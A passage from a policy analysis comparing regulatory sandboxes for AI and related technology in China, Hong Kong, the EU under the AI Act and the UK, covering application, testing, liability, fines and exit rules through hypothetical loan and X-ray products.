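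Wang described the bases at the same press conference as the sandboxes. Securities Times reports that he wants the bases to coordinate computing power, models and data for each industry, speed up standard-setting, and make AI cheaper to adopt. A base could host a sandbox's testing stage, but the tests could count towards permission to sell only if a regulator took part.

The National Energy Administration runs separate pilots in which the energy company that will use the AI takes the first step. In 2026, it listed 51 valuable uses of AI in energy, such as planning an electricity grid. An energy company willing to open one of these uses to outsiders finds an AI supplier, and the two apply together. Provincial energy departments and the head offices of state energy companies can each recommend up to ten projects. This solves the start-up's problem of finding a real place to test, but the scheme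 does not grant a licence.

### Testing financial products on real customers

The central bank's fintech trials are much closer to what Wang outlined. The People's Bank of China launched them in Beijing in December 2019 and published the first six projects the following month. In one, the bank ICBC used sensors to trace goods so that it could lend to companies in the supply chain with more confidence. In 2020, the central bank extended the trials to eight more places, including Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chongqing. One of Chongqing's early projects was an AI banking service that understood the local dialect.

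A licensed institution must lead the trial of a financial service. A technology company without a licence can join as a partner, or can offer a technical product for testing if a licensed institution supplies the setting. If the bank entered its hypothetical loan agent, which recommends whether to grant personal loans, being in the sandbox would not allow the agent's developer to lend to people by itself.

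The bank writes a declaration that describes the service, the expected number of users, the security tests and the risks. In it, the bank must also assess whether the service complies with existing law, so it enters the trial with a product it already believes to be legal. The trial may help the bank settle how to interpret a rule, but it doesn't exempt the bank from data protection or lending rules.

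The central bank's local branch then publishes the declaration and invites comments, usually for about a week. A rival bank might point out a security weakness, or a consumer group might ask why the agent needs two years of account records. A week gives the public little time to find the notice and understand the system, but press reports on E-Town mention no public comment at all, only a decision by officials and experts.

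Once the branch has registered the project, the bank tests it with real customers on a limited scale. It monitors the risks, keeps an emergency plan ready and takes complaints. Customers can also complain to an industry body. In 2020 the central bank issued technical standards for testing, security and risk monitoring, which gave the cities a common basis.

The declaration must also explain who pays when something goes wrong. Banks commonly promise to use reserves or insurance to compensate customers for losses that were not the customers' fault. E-Town's reported terms include no such promise. The banks' promise is probably the best existing model for Wang's "risk buffer", since an injured customer doesn't have to wait for officials to work out whose software failed.

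The model suits some losses better than others. If a payment system sends 5,000 yuan to the wrong account, the bank can return 5,000 yuan. If the loan agent wrongly advises against lending to a delivery driver, the driver loses no deposit but might be unable to afford a repair or have to take a more expensive loan elsewhere. It would be hard to calculate how much a reserve fund should pay for that. The bank would also need to offer loan applicants a quick second decision by somebody who hadn't seen the agent's recommendation.

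At the end of the trial, the bank reports the results for evaluation. A successful service moves into normal operation under ordinary supervision. If the project fails or the bank gives up, the bank has to close it in an orderly way, which includes settling customers' claims and dealing with their data. Customers might spend years repaying loans from the loan agent's trial, so the bank would still have duties to them after the trial ended.

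The local branches had announced more than 100 projects by the end of 2021, and the first had completed their tests by 2022. The numbers of entries and completed tests are poor measures of success. A bank might withdraw because the product was dangerous, nobody wanted it, or a new manager had other plans. A useful failure rate could be calculated only if the central bank published the outcome of every project and the reason for it.

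Some of the early projects also look rather ordinary. Fast online loans to small businesses were hardly new in 2020, and a bank could probably have launched one without a special trial. Testing a new procedure on familiar products is safe, but it shows less about how the procedure would work for a product that regulators don't understand.

The securities regulator started its own fintech trial in Beijing in 2021. A company whose AI advises on both savings and shares could therefore face two financial sandboxes in the same city.

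### Hong Kong's generative AI sandbox

Hong Kong has its own courts, common-law system and financial regulators, and the mainland's rules on generative AI don't apply there. Its experience can inform the NDRC's plan, but the NDRC couldn't extend its sandboxes to Hong Kong's banks.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has run a general fintech sandbox since 2016. Banks in it can try a product on a limited number of customers before they meet all of the authority's usual supervisory requirements. The authority can grant this relief because it sets those requirements itself.

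The Hong Kong Monetary Authority opened its generative AI sandbox in 2024 with Cyberport, a government-backed technology park. The sandbox mainly offers guidance and computing power. The first group had 15 uses of AI from ten banks, and the second, announced in 2025, had 27 from 20 banks. Banks with little AI hardware could test a large model on Cyberport's machines and talk to supervisors while still designing the product.

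In 2026, regulators extended the scheme as GenA.I. Sandbox++. 今日热点网's *Testin云测解读金管局GenA.I.沙盒++* (2026), a promotional article for a software-testing company, reports that the securities, insurance and pension regulators joined the monetary authority. The sandbox now covers securities, wealth management, insurance, pensions and stored-value payments as well as banking. It focuses on risk management, fraud prevention and customer experience, and still provides supervisory advice, technical support and access to Cyberport's processors.

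The article comes from a source with an obvious interest in selling more testing, but it makes a good point about leaving the trial. The fraud patterns in a model's training data may be out of date within half a year, and the model can keep running normally while it misses more and more fraud. A good result at the end of a six-month trial therefore does not guarantee good results over the next six months, and a regulator could reasonably require the bank to repeat some of the tests after it leaves.

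The extension is also a small example of several regulators sharing one sandbox. A company with an AI assistant for insurance and pensions can now apply to one scheme for both. However, all four regulators work in finance and know many of the same companies, so a health regulator and a transport regulator would find it harder to agree on shared procedures.

### A sandbox for cars already on sale

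In April 2022, the State Administration for Market Regulation and four other authorities announced a voluntary safety sandbox for cars. It covers new technology such as automated driving and remote software updates, and focuses on cars already on the market. The administration's later sandbox for boilers and lifts, by contrast, tests equipment before sale.

For example, a carmaker might apply to test automatic lane-changing software that it has already sent to customers. Experts would assess the technology and the proposed tests. The company would then test the software in depth, perhaps in heavy rain or beside an unusually shaped lorry, and report the results before the project left the sandbox. The authorities hoped that companies would find problems earlier and improve their designs, and that officials would learn about technology for which standards were missing or out of date.

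A company that finds a dangerous defect must still recall the cars, because the duty comes from a State Council regulation that the administration can't suspend. The sandbox can help the company find the defect and discuss a remedy, but other drivers would remain in danger if only sandbox participants were told about it.

A carmaker that tests more thoroughly than its rivals may find more defects and have to announce more recalls. The company could still benefit, since a defect costs less to fix before it has caused many crashes, but its marketing department might worry more about the bad publicity. Error tolerance would help if it meant a smaller penalty for a company that found and reported its own mistake, but any delay in telling drivers would be unacceptable.

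Carmakers can change software remotely after sale, much as the X-ray company does every month. In response, the authorities have required carmakers since 2025 to file their plans for a remote update with the industry ministry before sending it out. A car sandbox could show which small updates need less scrutiny, but joining one doesn't in itself remove the filing duty.

### Letting automated cars onto the road

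Local road tests are the largest of these trials. National rules issued in 2018 let cities approve tests of automated vehicles on chosen public roads, and a 2021 revision added trials that carry passengers or goods. A company must test the vehicle on closed ground first and have accident insurance of at least 5 million yuan per vehicle, or an equivalent guarantee. By mid-2024, the industry ministry counted more than 7,700 licences and 120 million kilometres of testing nationwide.

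A company with a test permit still needs the industry ministry to approve a car model before selling it to the public. In November 2023, four ministries began a trial of product approval and road use for level 3 and level 4 cars, which can drive themselves in set conditions. At level 3, a driver must take over when the system signals, while at level 4 the system can deal with a failure without a driver's help.

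A carmaker applies jointly with the company that will operate the vehicles, and the city where they will run takes part. The ministries choose the participants. The carmaker then tests the car model and submits the safety evidence, and the industry ministry decides whether to approve the model. The approval can limit how long, where and under what conditions the car may drive itself. Once the model is approved, the operator registers and insures the vehicles, starts using them and reports on their performance.

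This trial can relax a real requirement because the ministry's own 2018 measures on vehicle approval allow exemptions. A carmaker can request one when new technology prevents a model from meeting an approval condition. The ministry assesses the request and can attach limits on time and place.

In June 2024, the ministries announced nine groups, whose carmakers included BYD, NIO, Changan and BAIC. The first approvals came in December 2025 and covered two level 3 models. Changan's car may drive itself in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing, at up to 50 kilometres an hour. BAIC's Arcfox may drive itself on certain Beijing expressways, at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The operating companies, not private buyers, run the cars.

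The limits on roads and speeds are an example of containment. At 50 kilometres an hour in a traffic queue, the system has fewer situations to handle than at full speed on a mountain road, and a crash is less likely to kill somebody. The companies waited a long time for approval, and seven of the nine groups still had none when the first two got theirs. Monthly model updates would be difficult to combine with an 18-month approval process, so companies need to know early which changes require another review.

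Under the trial's rules, if the automated car is liable for a crash, the operating company also has to compensate the victim first, and can then recover the money from the carmaker or software developer responsible. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim without finding out whether a camera, a map or a piece of code caused the crash. Wang's sandboxes could use the same rule fairly easily, at least for products with one clear operator.

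Shenzhen has gone further, using its powers as a special economic zone. Its 2022 ordinance on automated vehicles accepts models from a city catalogue as well as the national one, and allows driverless cars in areas the authorities choose. The owner or manager of a driverless car is liable for an accident, but can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused it.

Authorities can suspend national trials when a system has a serious safety problem or a participant breaks its commitments. Accidents have also interrupted local trials. In December 2025, a robotaxi run by Hello, a bike-sharing and ride-hailing company, hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, Hunan, and Hello's testing there reportedly stopped. Stopping quickly makes sense because every car in a fleet may have the same fault.

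Restarting is harder to plan because a city has to decide whether the company has found the cause, whether the correction works, and whether similar cars in other cities should stop too. For an AI product sold across the country, one city's pause would achieve little if the same software kept running elsewhere. A national sandbox system would need a fast way to tell other cities about a pause, which is more urgent than mutual recognition of good results.

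### How the NDRC's plan compares

Most of the procedure Wang outlined has been in use for years. The fintech trials have an application, a test with customers, a compensation plan and an exit. The vehicle trials have all of these in some form, along with formal powers to suspend. The table compares the national trials with Wang's outline.

| | Fintech trials | Car safety sandbox | Automated-vehicle approval trial | Wang's outline |
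|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Central bank | Market regulator, with four other authorities | Four ministries | NDRC supports; operator not named |
| Who applies | Licensed institution, for a financial service | Company, voluntarily | Carmaker with an operator | Not stated |
| Relief from a duty | None by default | None from recalls | Ministry can exempt a model from its own approval conditions | "Wider room for trial and error" |
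| Who pays for harm | Institution's compensation plan | Ordinary liability | Operator first, then whoever was at fault | Plans to buffer risk |
| End of trial | Normal operation or orderly closure | Report and exit | Continued or wider use, suspension or withdrawal | Exit rules promised |

The main new feature would be a single set of procedures for several fields. A bank can enter a loan agent in the fintech trials, but the agent's developer can't enter its diagnostic software, and the car trials accept neither product. Under a shared procedure, companies in all three fields might fill in the same first application, publish the same basic facts and follow the same rules for reporting an accident. The regulator for each field could then set the tests and limits. This is only one possible reading of Wang's sentence, but such an arrangement would preserve the expertise of the existing schemes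 and save companies from learning a new process each time.

A common procedure would be most useful for products that don't fit an existing trial, such as an AI agent that works across several fields. The authorities could agree on one lead regulator and one place to send complaints, even if each still enforced its own rules.

Wang also emphasized error tolerance more than the earlier national trials did. The central bank's procedure focuses on preventing and compensating for losses, and the rules for the vehicle trials specify who is liable.

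The NDRC can't license an AI company at the end of a trial, so its main contribution could be the pilot bases. It might work for a company to test its product at a base, then enter a limited trial under the regulator that can license it. The regulator would need to help design the tests at the base, or the company could arrive with six months of results that don't cover what the regulator needs to know.

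## The EU's AI sandboxes

The European Union legislated for AI sandboxes first and is setting them up slowly. Under Articles 57 to 63 of the AI Act, in force since August 2024, national authorities must set up sandboxes. The articles also describe what should happen inside them. The EU amended these articles in July 2026, and the European Commission, its executive, adopted the detailed rules on 10 November, a week after Wang spoke.

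The Act places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" AI. One group of high-risk systems covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or judging whether somebody can repay a loan, and would include the loan agent. The other covers AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices, and would include the X-ray software. Before selling either, the company that developed it (the "provider") must show through a "conformity assessment" that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For medical devices, this assessment usually involves an independent testing organisation known as a notified body.

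### One sandbox per country, at least

The current text of *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* (ai-act-law.eu) requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the original deadline by a year. Countries can share a sandbox, or join an existing one if their companies get equivalent coverage. They may also add regional and local ones.

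The adopted Omnibus also allows the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, to open a sandbox at EU level, but does not require it to do so or set a date. Under the Commission's proposal, as the law firm CMS described it, the office would have run one from 2028.

This sandbox would take only systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or group that developed the model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Smaller companies would get priority, though few of them train their own general-purpose models. The X-ray company would normally have to use a national sandbox even if it had trained its own general-purpose model, because the Omnibus generally leaves AI in medical devices to national authorities.

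Sandboxes for particular sectors are an optional extra. In the recitals explaining its implementing rules, reproduced on the Norwegian legal site Europalov (*KI-forordningen*, 2026), the Commission recommends them for areas of strategic importance and areas where the law is especially hard to apply. An authority with one general sandbox may also concentrate on a few sectors at a time, particularly in the early phases. This could closely resemble Wang's sandboxes for "different fields", except that the EU starts from a general scheme to which any provider can apply.

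### From application to exit report

The X-ray company could apply to its national sandbox together with the hospitals. *Article 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the authority three months to decide and makes participation free for small and medium-sized companies, apart from exceptional costs. Larger companies may have to pay what the service costs.

According to the recitals on Europalov, the authority considers what is legally or practically difficult about the project, how much regulators and the rest of the sector would learn from it, whether it benefits the public, and how new it is. An old technique in a new setting or a better safety measure can count as new. The authority can also limit the number of participants to what its staff can handle. A rejected company can appeal, and the authority must give its reasons and show the company its file.

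The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets the objectives, conditions, timetable, methods and safeguards. The plan would include the limits on the X-ray trial, including how far each monthly update may go. If the trial involves real patients, the plan must include the details of that testing. The Omnibus added this requirement so that companies would not need to go through two procedures. The Act sets no maximum length for a trial, and the authority can extend it.

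During the trial, the authority supervises the tests and advises the company on what the Act requires, such as how often to recheck accuracy after an update. The data protection authority takes part because scans are personal data, and the medical device regulator would join for questions in its area.

If a significant risk to patients appears, the company must reduce it. If it can't, the authority can suspend the trial temporarily or permanently, and must tell the AI Office if it does. A company that finds and corrects a fault can continue, so E-Town's condition of no safety accidents, read strictly, is harsher than the EU's rule.

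At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The company can also ask for written proof of what it completed successfully. It can give both documents to the notified body, which must take them "positively into account" and speed up its assessment "to a reasonable extent". Neither document is an approval. Under the recitals, leaving a sandbox creates no presumption that the product complies with the Act, so a notified body could still refuse to certify the X-ray software after a faultless trial.

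It is unclear how much time this will save, because a notified body is responsible for its own certificates and has good reason to repeat tests it doesn't trust. The recitals encourage authorities to involve notified bodies during the trial, as long as those bodies stay independent. The company would probably benefit more from getting the notified body's opinion of the test design in the first month than from receiving a favourable report in the last month.

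Other companies may learn less from the sandboxes than they hoped, because an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. Even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read it. A company whose trial went badly has little reason to agree. National authorities must publish annual reports, or at least abstracts, and the full reports must cover incidents and lessons, so some problems should still become public.

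### Protection from fines

The main legal benefit of taking part is that authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the AI Act if the participant keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith (Article 57(12)). The same protection applies to other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

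The company's duties remain, and authorities can still order it to correct a problem or stop. It also remains liable for any damage to third parties, so a patient whose tumour the software missed could claim compensation just as they could without the sandbox. 张广伟's complaint that the scheme does not reduce participants' liability is accurate, though this may benefit patients.

The protection also depends on which authorities took part. If the trial raised a question of consumer law and the consumer authority had not taken part, that authority could still impose a fine. It is also unclear whether providers are protected from fines, because the sentence on liability refers to "providers and prospective providers", but the one on fines mentions only prospective providers. This may not matter much, since the sandboxes are for systems that are not yet on sale. The hospitals are in neither category,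 so the clause may not protect them.

For the next year or so, protection from fines under data protection law may well matter more to companies in a sandbox than protection from fines under the AI Act. Much of the testing companies do before sale falls outside the Act, and its high-risk duties don't apply yet. The GDPR already applies in full, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

### Reusing old scans

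Article 59 of the AI Act allows a company in a sandbox to reuse data collected for another purpose, such as old scans that hospitals took to treat patients, to develop AI that serves a substantial public interest in certain areas, including health, the environment, transport safety and public administration. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus did not change this article.

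According to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), a company may use personal data in the sandbox only if it needs the data to meet the high-risk requirements and anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate. Article 59 also requires the company to keep the data in a separate, protected computing environment and delete it afterwards.

Another condition, which WilmerHale describes as particularly challenging, is that the processing must not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people whose data the company uses. If medical software reread a scan from 2023 and found a tumour that the radiologist had missed, the condition, read literally, would stop the hospital from acting on the finding, which doctors would not accept. The plan would presumably have to let a radiologist look at the scan again as part of ordinary care.

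For the loan agent, the bank would need another legal basis to reuse its customers' records, because consumer lending isn't one of the listed public interests.

### Testing without a sandbox

Companies can also test high-risk AI on real people without joining a sandbox. Article 60 requires the company to send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can start, unless national law requires explicit approval. The test can last six months and may be extended by another six. Staff must be able to reverse or ignore the system's output.

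Participants have to give informed consent, but the recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces beside the article on consent makes an exception for law enforcement. The exception may be necessary for some tests, but it removes the consent requirement where people are least able to refuse to take part.

Article 60 used to cover only the uses listed in Annex III. The current version, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, adds several kinds of regulated product, including medical devices, so the X-ray company can now choose between a sandbox and testing on its own. Testing on its own could let it start about two months sooner, but it would get no exit report and no protection from fines. A company that already understands its duties would probably prefer to test on its own, while one that doesn't know how the Act treats monthly updates has more to gain from a sandbox.

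Cars and aircraft belong to a separate group of products, and the Omnibus moved machinery into it. For this group, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act Testing of high-risk AI systems* lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests outside a sandbox. The Act's sandbox provisions apply to these high-risk products only once each industry's laws include the high-risk requirements, which must happen by 2 August 2028 for machinery. Until then, a company with a high-risk factory robot may get little from a scheme described as open to any provider.

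Articles 62 and 63, the last two in this part of the Act, help small companies whether or not they enter a sandbox. Article 62 provides for training, advice and lower assessment fees. Article 63 allows a simpler quality management system, and the Omnibus extended this option from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones that have no partner or linked companies.

### Why join before the duties apply?

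The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the duties because technical standards and many national authorities were late. They will now apply to Annex III uses, including the loan agent, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, including the X-ray software, from 2 August 2028.

The new dates leave some companies little time for a trial. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, and takes the full three months to decide on an application, the loan agent would enter in early November, a month before its duties begin. The X-ray software would have nine months before its duties begin, enough for a six-month trial and a hurried assessment. The loan agent is still better off than under the original timetable, when the sandboxes and the Annex III duties were due on the same day.

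The postponement also weakens the case for joining early. Advice that a company gets in 2026 might no longer apply once the standards are published, and few managers want to spend six months preparing for a duty that the EU has already postponed once.

Companies have a further incentive to stay out. The Omnibus confirms that a company can keep selling a type of system it lawfully put on the market before the relevant date, without meeting the new duties, until the design changes significantly. A company with a finished loan agent might do better to launch it in autumn 2027 than to spend that autumn in a sandbox. The X-ray company couldn't rely on this for long, because one of its monthly updates would eventually count as a significant change. Its system needs certification as a medical device in any case.

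The sandbox will probably appeal most to companies whose products change often, or whose customers want evidence regardless of what the law requires. For example, a hospital deciding whether to trust the software in 2027 may want that evidence even though the duties don't start until 2028.

### Spain's pilot and the other countries

Spain began its sandbox before the Act was final. A royal decree of November 2023 set up a pilot of up to three years, and in April 2025 the government chose 12 high-risk systems to take part. The companies applied the Act's requirements to their own systems with advice from officials and experts, then assessed the results themselves.

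The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a briefing on national progress, covers Spain's pilot and the 16 guides that came out of it. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published these guides on subjects such as risk management and human oversight in December 2025. They are probably the pilot's most useful product, since companies that never applied can use them. The pilot included twelve systems, which is very few for a country of Spain's size.

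The pilot's main limitation is that it ran before the high-risk duties applied to anyone. It could test whether companies understood the requirements, but not whether a notified body would accept an exit report or a court would respect the protection from fines.

Spain took about 17 months to get from the decree to a list of participants. A country that waited for the Commission's implementing rules, published on 11 November 2026, has less than nine months to open its sandbox. However, it can learn from Spain's experience, and it only needs to have the sandbox operating by the deadline, not to have completed a trial.

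It is unclear how many member states had in late 2026 a working sandbox of the kind the Act requires. The AI Office must publish a list, but the list has to include planned sandboxes as well as existing ones, and countries use the word "sandbox" for different things. France's data protection authority has run sandboxes since 2021, and Denmark opened one for AI in 2024. Both concentrate on data protection law, so neither automatically satisfies Article 57. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, still described the implementing rules as work in progress in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, an explanatory page for companies. The current deadline is eight months away, so a country without an open sandbox has missed only the original one.

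### Delay and uneven standards

The European Parliamentary Research Service criticised the timetable in April 2026 because member states had to design sandboxes and train staff without implementing rules from the Commission. The Omnibus and the November rules have since addressed part of this complaint by giving countries another year and a common procedure, although the procedure came three months into that year.

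The briefing also warns that some authorities could have far more resources than others, and that companies might deliberately choose the less strict sandboxes. The Commission's answer is common selection criteria and templates, which authorities may adjust only where strictly necessary. Small countries can also pool their staff in a joint sandbox. Templates will make the paperwork similar, but authorities will still need engineers who can tell when a company's accuracy test is too easy.

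A lax sandbox can't by itself put a dangerous product on the market, because the product still has to go through conformity assessment. The protection from fines is a bigger weakness. Under Article 58, participation should have the same legal effects across the Union, so a company that followed a lenient authority's bad advice in good faith might be safe from fines in stricter countries too. Nobody has tested this yet, and the stricter authorities could at least order the company to stop.

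EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning, and argues that this makes it a less stable environment. The Omnibus partly supports this complaint. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties it postponed were due to apply, so companies that had prepared on time had done the work early for nothing. But late standards caused the postponement, not sandboxes. If an authority discovers during a trial of one product that a requirement is unworkable, it can at least ask for a correction before thousands of companies have to comply.

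The EU seems to want more regulatory experiments. On 9 September, the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of every kind. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states have now agreed on the common principles, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). These principles allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The AI Act's sandboxes offer protection from fines but no general power to waive the Act's requirements, so the EU's general approach to sandboxes is now more permissive than its approach to AI sandboxes.

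### The EU's rules beside the NDRC's outline

| | EU AI Act | NDRC's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | Articles 57 to 63, with binding implementing rules | A clause in the Five-Year Plan and an official's statement; no national AI law yet |
| Coverage | At least one general sandbox per country; sector sandboxes optional | "Different fields", none of them named |
| Liability | Participant pays for harm; no fines if it follows the plan and guidance in good faith | More tolerance of mistakes promised; no stated change to fines or compensation |
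| Recognition across borders | Participation has the same legal effects in every member state | Mutual recognition of supervisory results, as an aim for AI supervision generally |

If an authority fined a European company for following the authority's own advice, the company could cite Article 57(12) of the AI Act in court. A Chinese company would have to argue from general rules on penalties, or show that the body with power over the particular requirement had changed it. But the EU has been slower to set up its sandboxes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and some countries may have no sandbox until 2027, while E-Town admitted its first company in the same month that it issued its trial plan.

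An AI product that passes its conformity assessment in one EU country can generally be sold in all of them, so a sandbox report that only speeds up the process a little can be enough for a company. In China, E-Town's sandbox leads only to a local licence, so copying the EU's clause on recognising sandbox participation would do little for Chinese companies unless the final approval were also valid nationwide.

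The EU's rule on fines would be easier for China to borrow. Under China's existing no-fault exemption, a company has to persuade officials that it was not at fault after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's rule, it has to show that it kept to the sandbox plan and followed the guidance in good faith, which is much easier to document. The change would affect only fines, so an injured patient could still claim compensation.

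## The UK's sandboxes, regulator by regulator

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox in 2016 and was offering companies protection from enforcement during approved tests years before the EU wrote its rule on fines. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), credits that sandbox with inspiring AI sandboxes in the EU, Japan, Singapore and elsewhere. The UK's medicines and data protection regulators have since opened their own, and each regulator runs its sandbox under rules it already enforces. The government now wants a sandbox that covers every sector, in which ministers could suspend parts of the law.

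### The Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox

A firm that wants to enter has to show that its product would serve the UK financial market, is genuinely new and offers consumers a clear benefit. It must also be ready to start testing and have a real need for the sandbox. The bank with the loan agent might fail the last test, because it already has permission to lend and could let software advise its loan officers without a special arrangement.

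A test usually lasts three to six months. The firm and an FCA case officer agree beforehand on the number of customers, the measures of success and what happens to customers if the test fails. The FCA then chooses from several tools, depending on the obstacle the firm faces.

The main obstacle for many start-ups is getting permission to operate. Running a regulated financial business without authorisation is a crime in the UK, and a five-person company may lack the capital and systems that full authorisation requires. The FCA can grant a restricted authorisation that covers only the test, such as loans to 200 customers, and lift the restriction once the company meets the full requirements. Linklaters' *Parliament introduces new bill to reform parts of UK financial services regulation* describes a bill that would also create provisional licences for start-ups.

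If a firm doesn't know how a rule applies to its product, the FCA can give it individual guidance. A firm that follows the guidance in the circumstances the guidance describes can expect the FCA to treat it as having complied with the rule.

The FCA can also waive or modify its own rules under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The rule must be unduly burdensome for the firm or fail to achieve its purpose, and the waiver must not harm the FCA's objectives, which include protecting consumers. The FCA can't waive an Act of Parliament, so its power has about the same limit as a Chinese ministry's.

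If neither guidance nor a waiver fits, the FCA can write a letter promising not to take enforcement action over the test. The promise holds only while the firm is open with the FCA, keeps to the agreed terms and treats its customers fairly. It doesn't bind other regulators or stop customers from claiming compensation. Firms in an EU sandbox get protection from fines automatically if they take part in good faith, whereas a British firm has to persuade the FCA to write the letter.

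The FCA admitted firms to its sandbox in seven batches between 2016 and 2021, accepting about 165 of about 500 applications. In the first batch, 18 of the 24 accepted firms went on to test. Since August 2021, firms have been able to apply at any time.

### The financial regulator's AI schemes

In 2025 the FCA added two schemes for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox, which opened that October, is for firms still experimenting. They get computing power and software from the chipmaker Nvidia, and data and advice from the regulator. Because they work away from real customers, the sandbox is mostly technical, and the FCA has few rules to relax. It resembles the computing service that Hong Kong's banks get at Cyberport.

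AI Live Testing is for firms with a finished system they are about to use on customers. The FCA and its technical partner, the British company Advai, help each firm decide how to check the system's performance and what to monitor after launch. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. The loan agent would fit this scheme well. The bank could ask, for example, how much more often the agent can refuse delivery drivers than salaried applicants before the bank should stop and investigate.

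Firms in AI Live Testing must still follow all the usual rules. The FCA decided against writing separate rules for AI, so there are none to waive. It relies on existing rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It is hard to work out what a "good outcome" requires of a model, and advice can help. The FCA published firms' comments on the scheme's design in September 2025 and has promised an evaluation, which should be more useful to other banks than the list of participants.

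### Medical AI and personal data

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened its AI Airlock in 2024. To enter, a product must be a new kind of AI medical device that could benefit patients or the National Health Service (NHS), and it must raise a regulatory problem that testing could help solve. A good device that fits the existing rules therefore does not qualify.

Philips joined the pilot with software that drafts the summary of a radiologist's findings, similar to the invented X-ray company's product. The pilot looked at how to detect statements an AI has made up, explain its output and monitor it after sale. The MHRA published reports on the pilot in 2025, which other developers can use.

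The second phase includes TORTUS, a tool that listens to consultations and writes clinical notes for the doctor to check. According to DSIT, the work with such developers covers how to keep updating their models at a pace that is safe for patients, without an excessive approval process. The X-ray company has this problem with its monthly updates. But the Airlock doesn't relax any rules, and a company that leaves it still needs the ordinary certification.

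The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has run a free sandbox since 2019. It takes projects that use personal data in a new way and could benefit the public. ICO staff agree a plan with the organisation and advise on how the law applies. They also give some assurance that an accidental breach during the project won't immediately lead to enforcement, provided the organisation cooperates. The ICO can't waive data protection law, because Parliament made it.

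The ICO publishes a report when a project ends. Onfido, an identity-checking company, used the sandbox to work on bias in its facial recognition, and Yoti used it to work on estimating children's ages from their faces. Competitors can read how the ICO applied the law to both projects. In the EU's AI sandboxes, an exit report becomes public only if the company agrees, so the NDRC would do better to copy the ICO if it wants other companies and cities to learn from a trial.

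### What the AI Growth Lab would add

DSIT proposed the AI Growth Lab on 21 October 2025 because most UK sandboxes offer only advice. If a statute prohibits a company's test, the company still can't run it in one of these sandboxes.

The proposal's radiology example shows the difference. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require identifiable, registered professionals to take responsibility for each scan, including its interpretation. An AI model can't hold a professional registration, so it may flag an abnormality or draft a report but can't legally replace the person who signs. The hypothetical X-ray trial, in which a doctor signs every report, would therefore comply with these regulations. The company would need the Growth Lab only if it wanted to test reports without a doctor's signature.

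*The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), which explain the government's legislative programme, show why ministers find this attractive. Nearly 750,000 imaging cases went unreported for more than four weeks over the past year. Demand for imaging is growing by about 7% a year, but the government expects the number of radiologists to grow by about 3.9%.

Delivery robots, another example, have no specific legal framework, and some laws on what may use roads and pavements date from 1835. In planning, AI would help officials assess evidence, but a person would still make the decision. It is less clear that this use needs a change in the law.

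Parliament would first pass an Act allowing ministers to create sandboxes through secondary legislation, which usually receives less debate than a bill. Each set of rules would modify named provisions for a limited time. Every participating company would get a licence listing its safeguards, monitoring and restrictions, and the Lab could end a trial at any time. If a trial succeeded, ministers could make the change permanent through secondary legislation, so that participants would not suddenly lose their permission and their competitors would have the same freedom.

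The UK has already tried a version of this in finance. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury modify legislation for financial market sandboxes. The Treasury used that power to create the Digital Securities Sandbox, where firms test new technology for issuing and settling shares and bonds. The sandbox involves only a few closely related laws, and the two regulators that run it, the Bank of England and the FCA, routinely work together. The Growth Lab would need to use the same legal technique in areas as different as hospitals, pavements and law firms.

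DSIT suggested two ways to run the Lab. The government could operate a single Lab, with the sector regulators on an oversight committee. Companies would then have one place to apply, and staff could draw on what the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, knows about upcoming models. Alternatively, a lead regulator could run each sandbox and form a consortium with others if a product crossed sectors. The department expected this second approach to suit heavily regulated fields, where the regulator's expertise matters most.

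The Lab's reach within the UK is also uncertain. It would cover matters reserved to the UK government, and DSIT hoped to work with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on the rest. Those governments largely control health care and planning, two of the three main examples. A trial could therefore be legal in England but not in Scotland, a milder form of the problem that Chinese companies face between provinces.

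### The protections that could not be relaxed

The proposal included "red lines", laws that no sandbox could modify. DSIT intended them to cover consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protection and intellectual property. Different lists appear in a question in the same document and in later statements.

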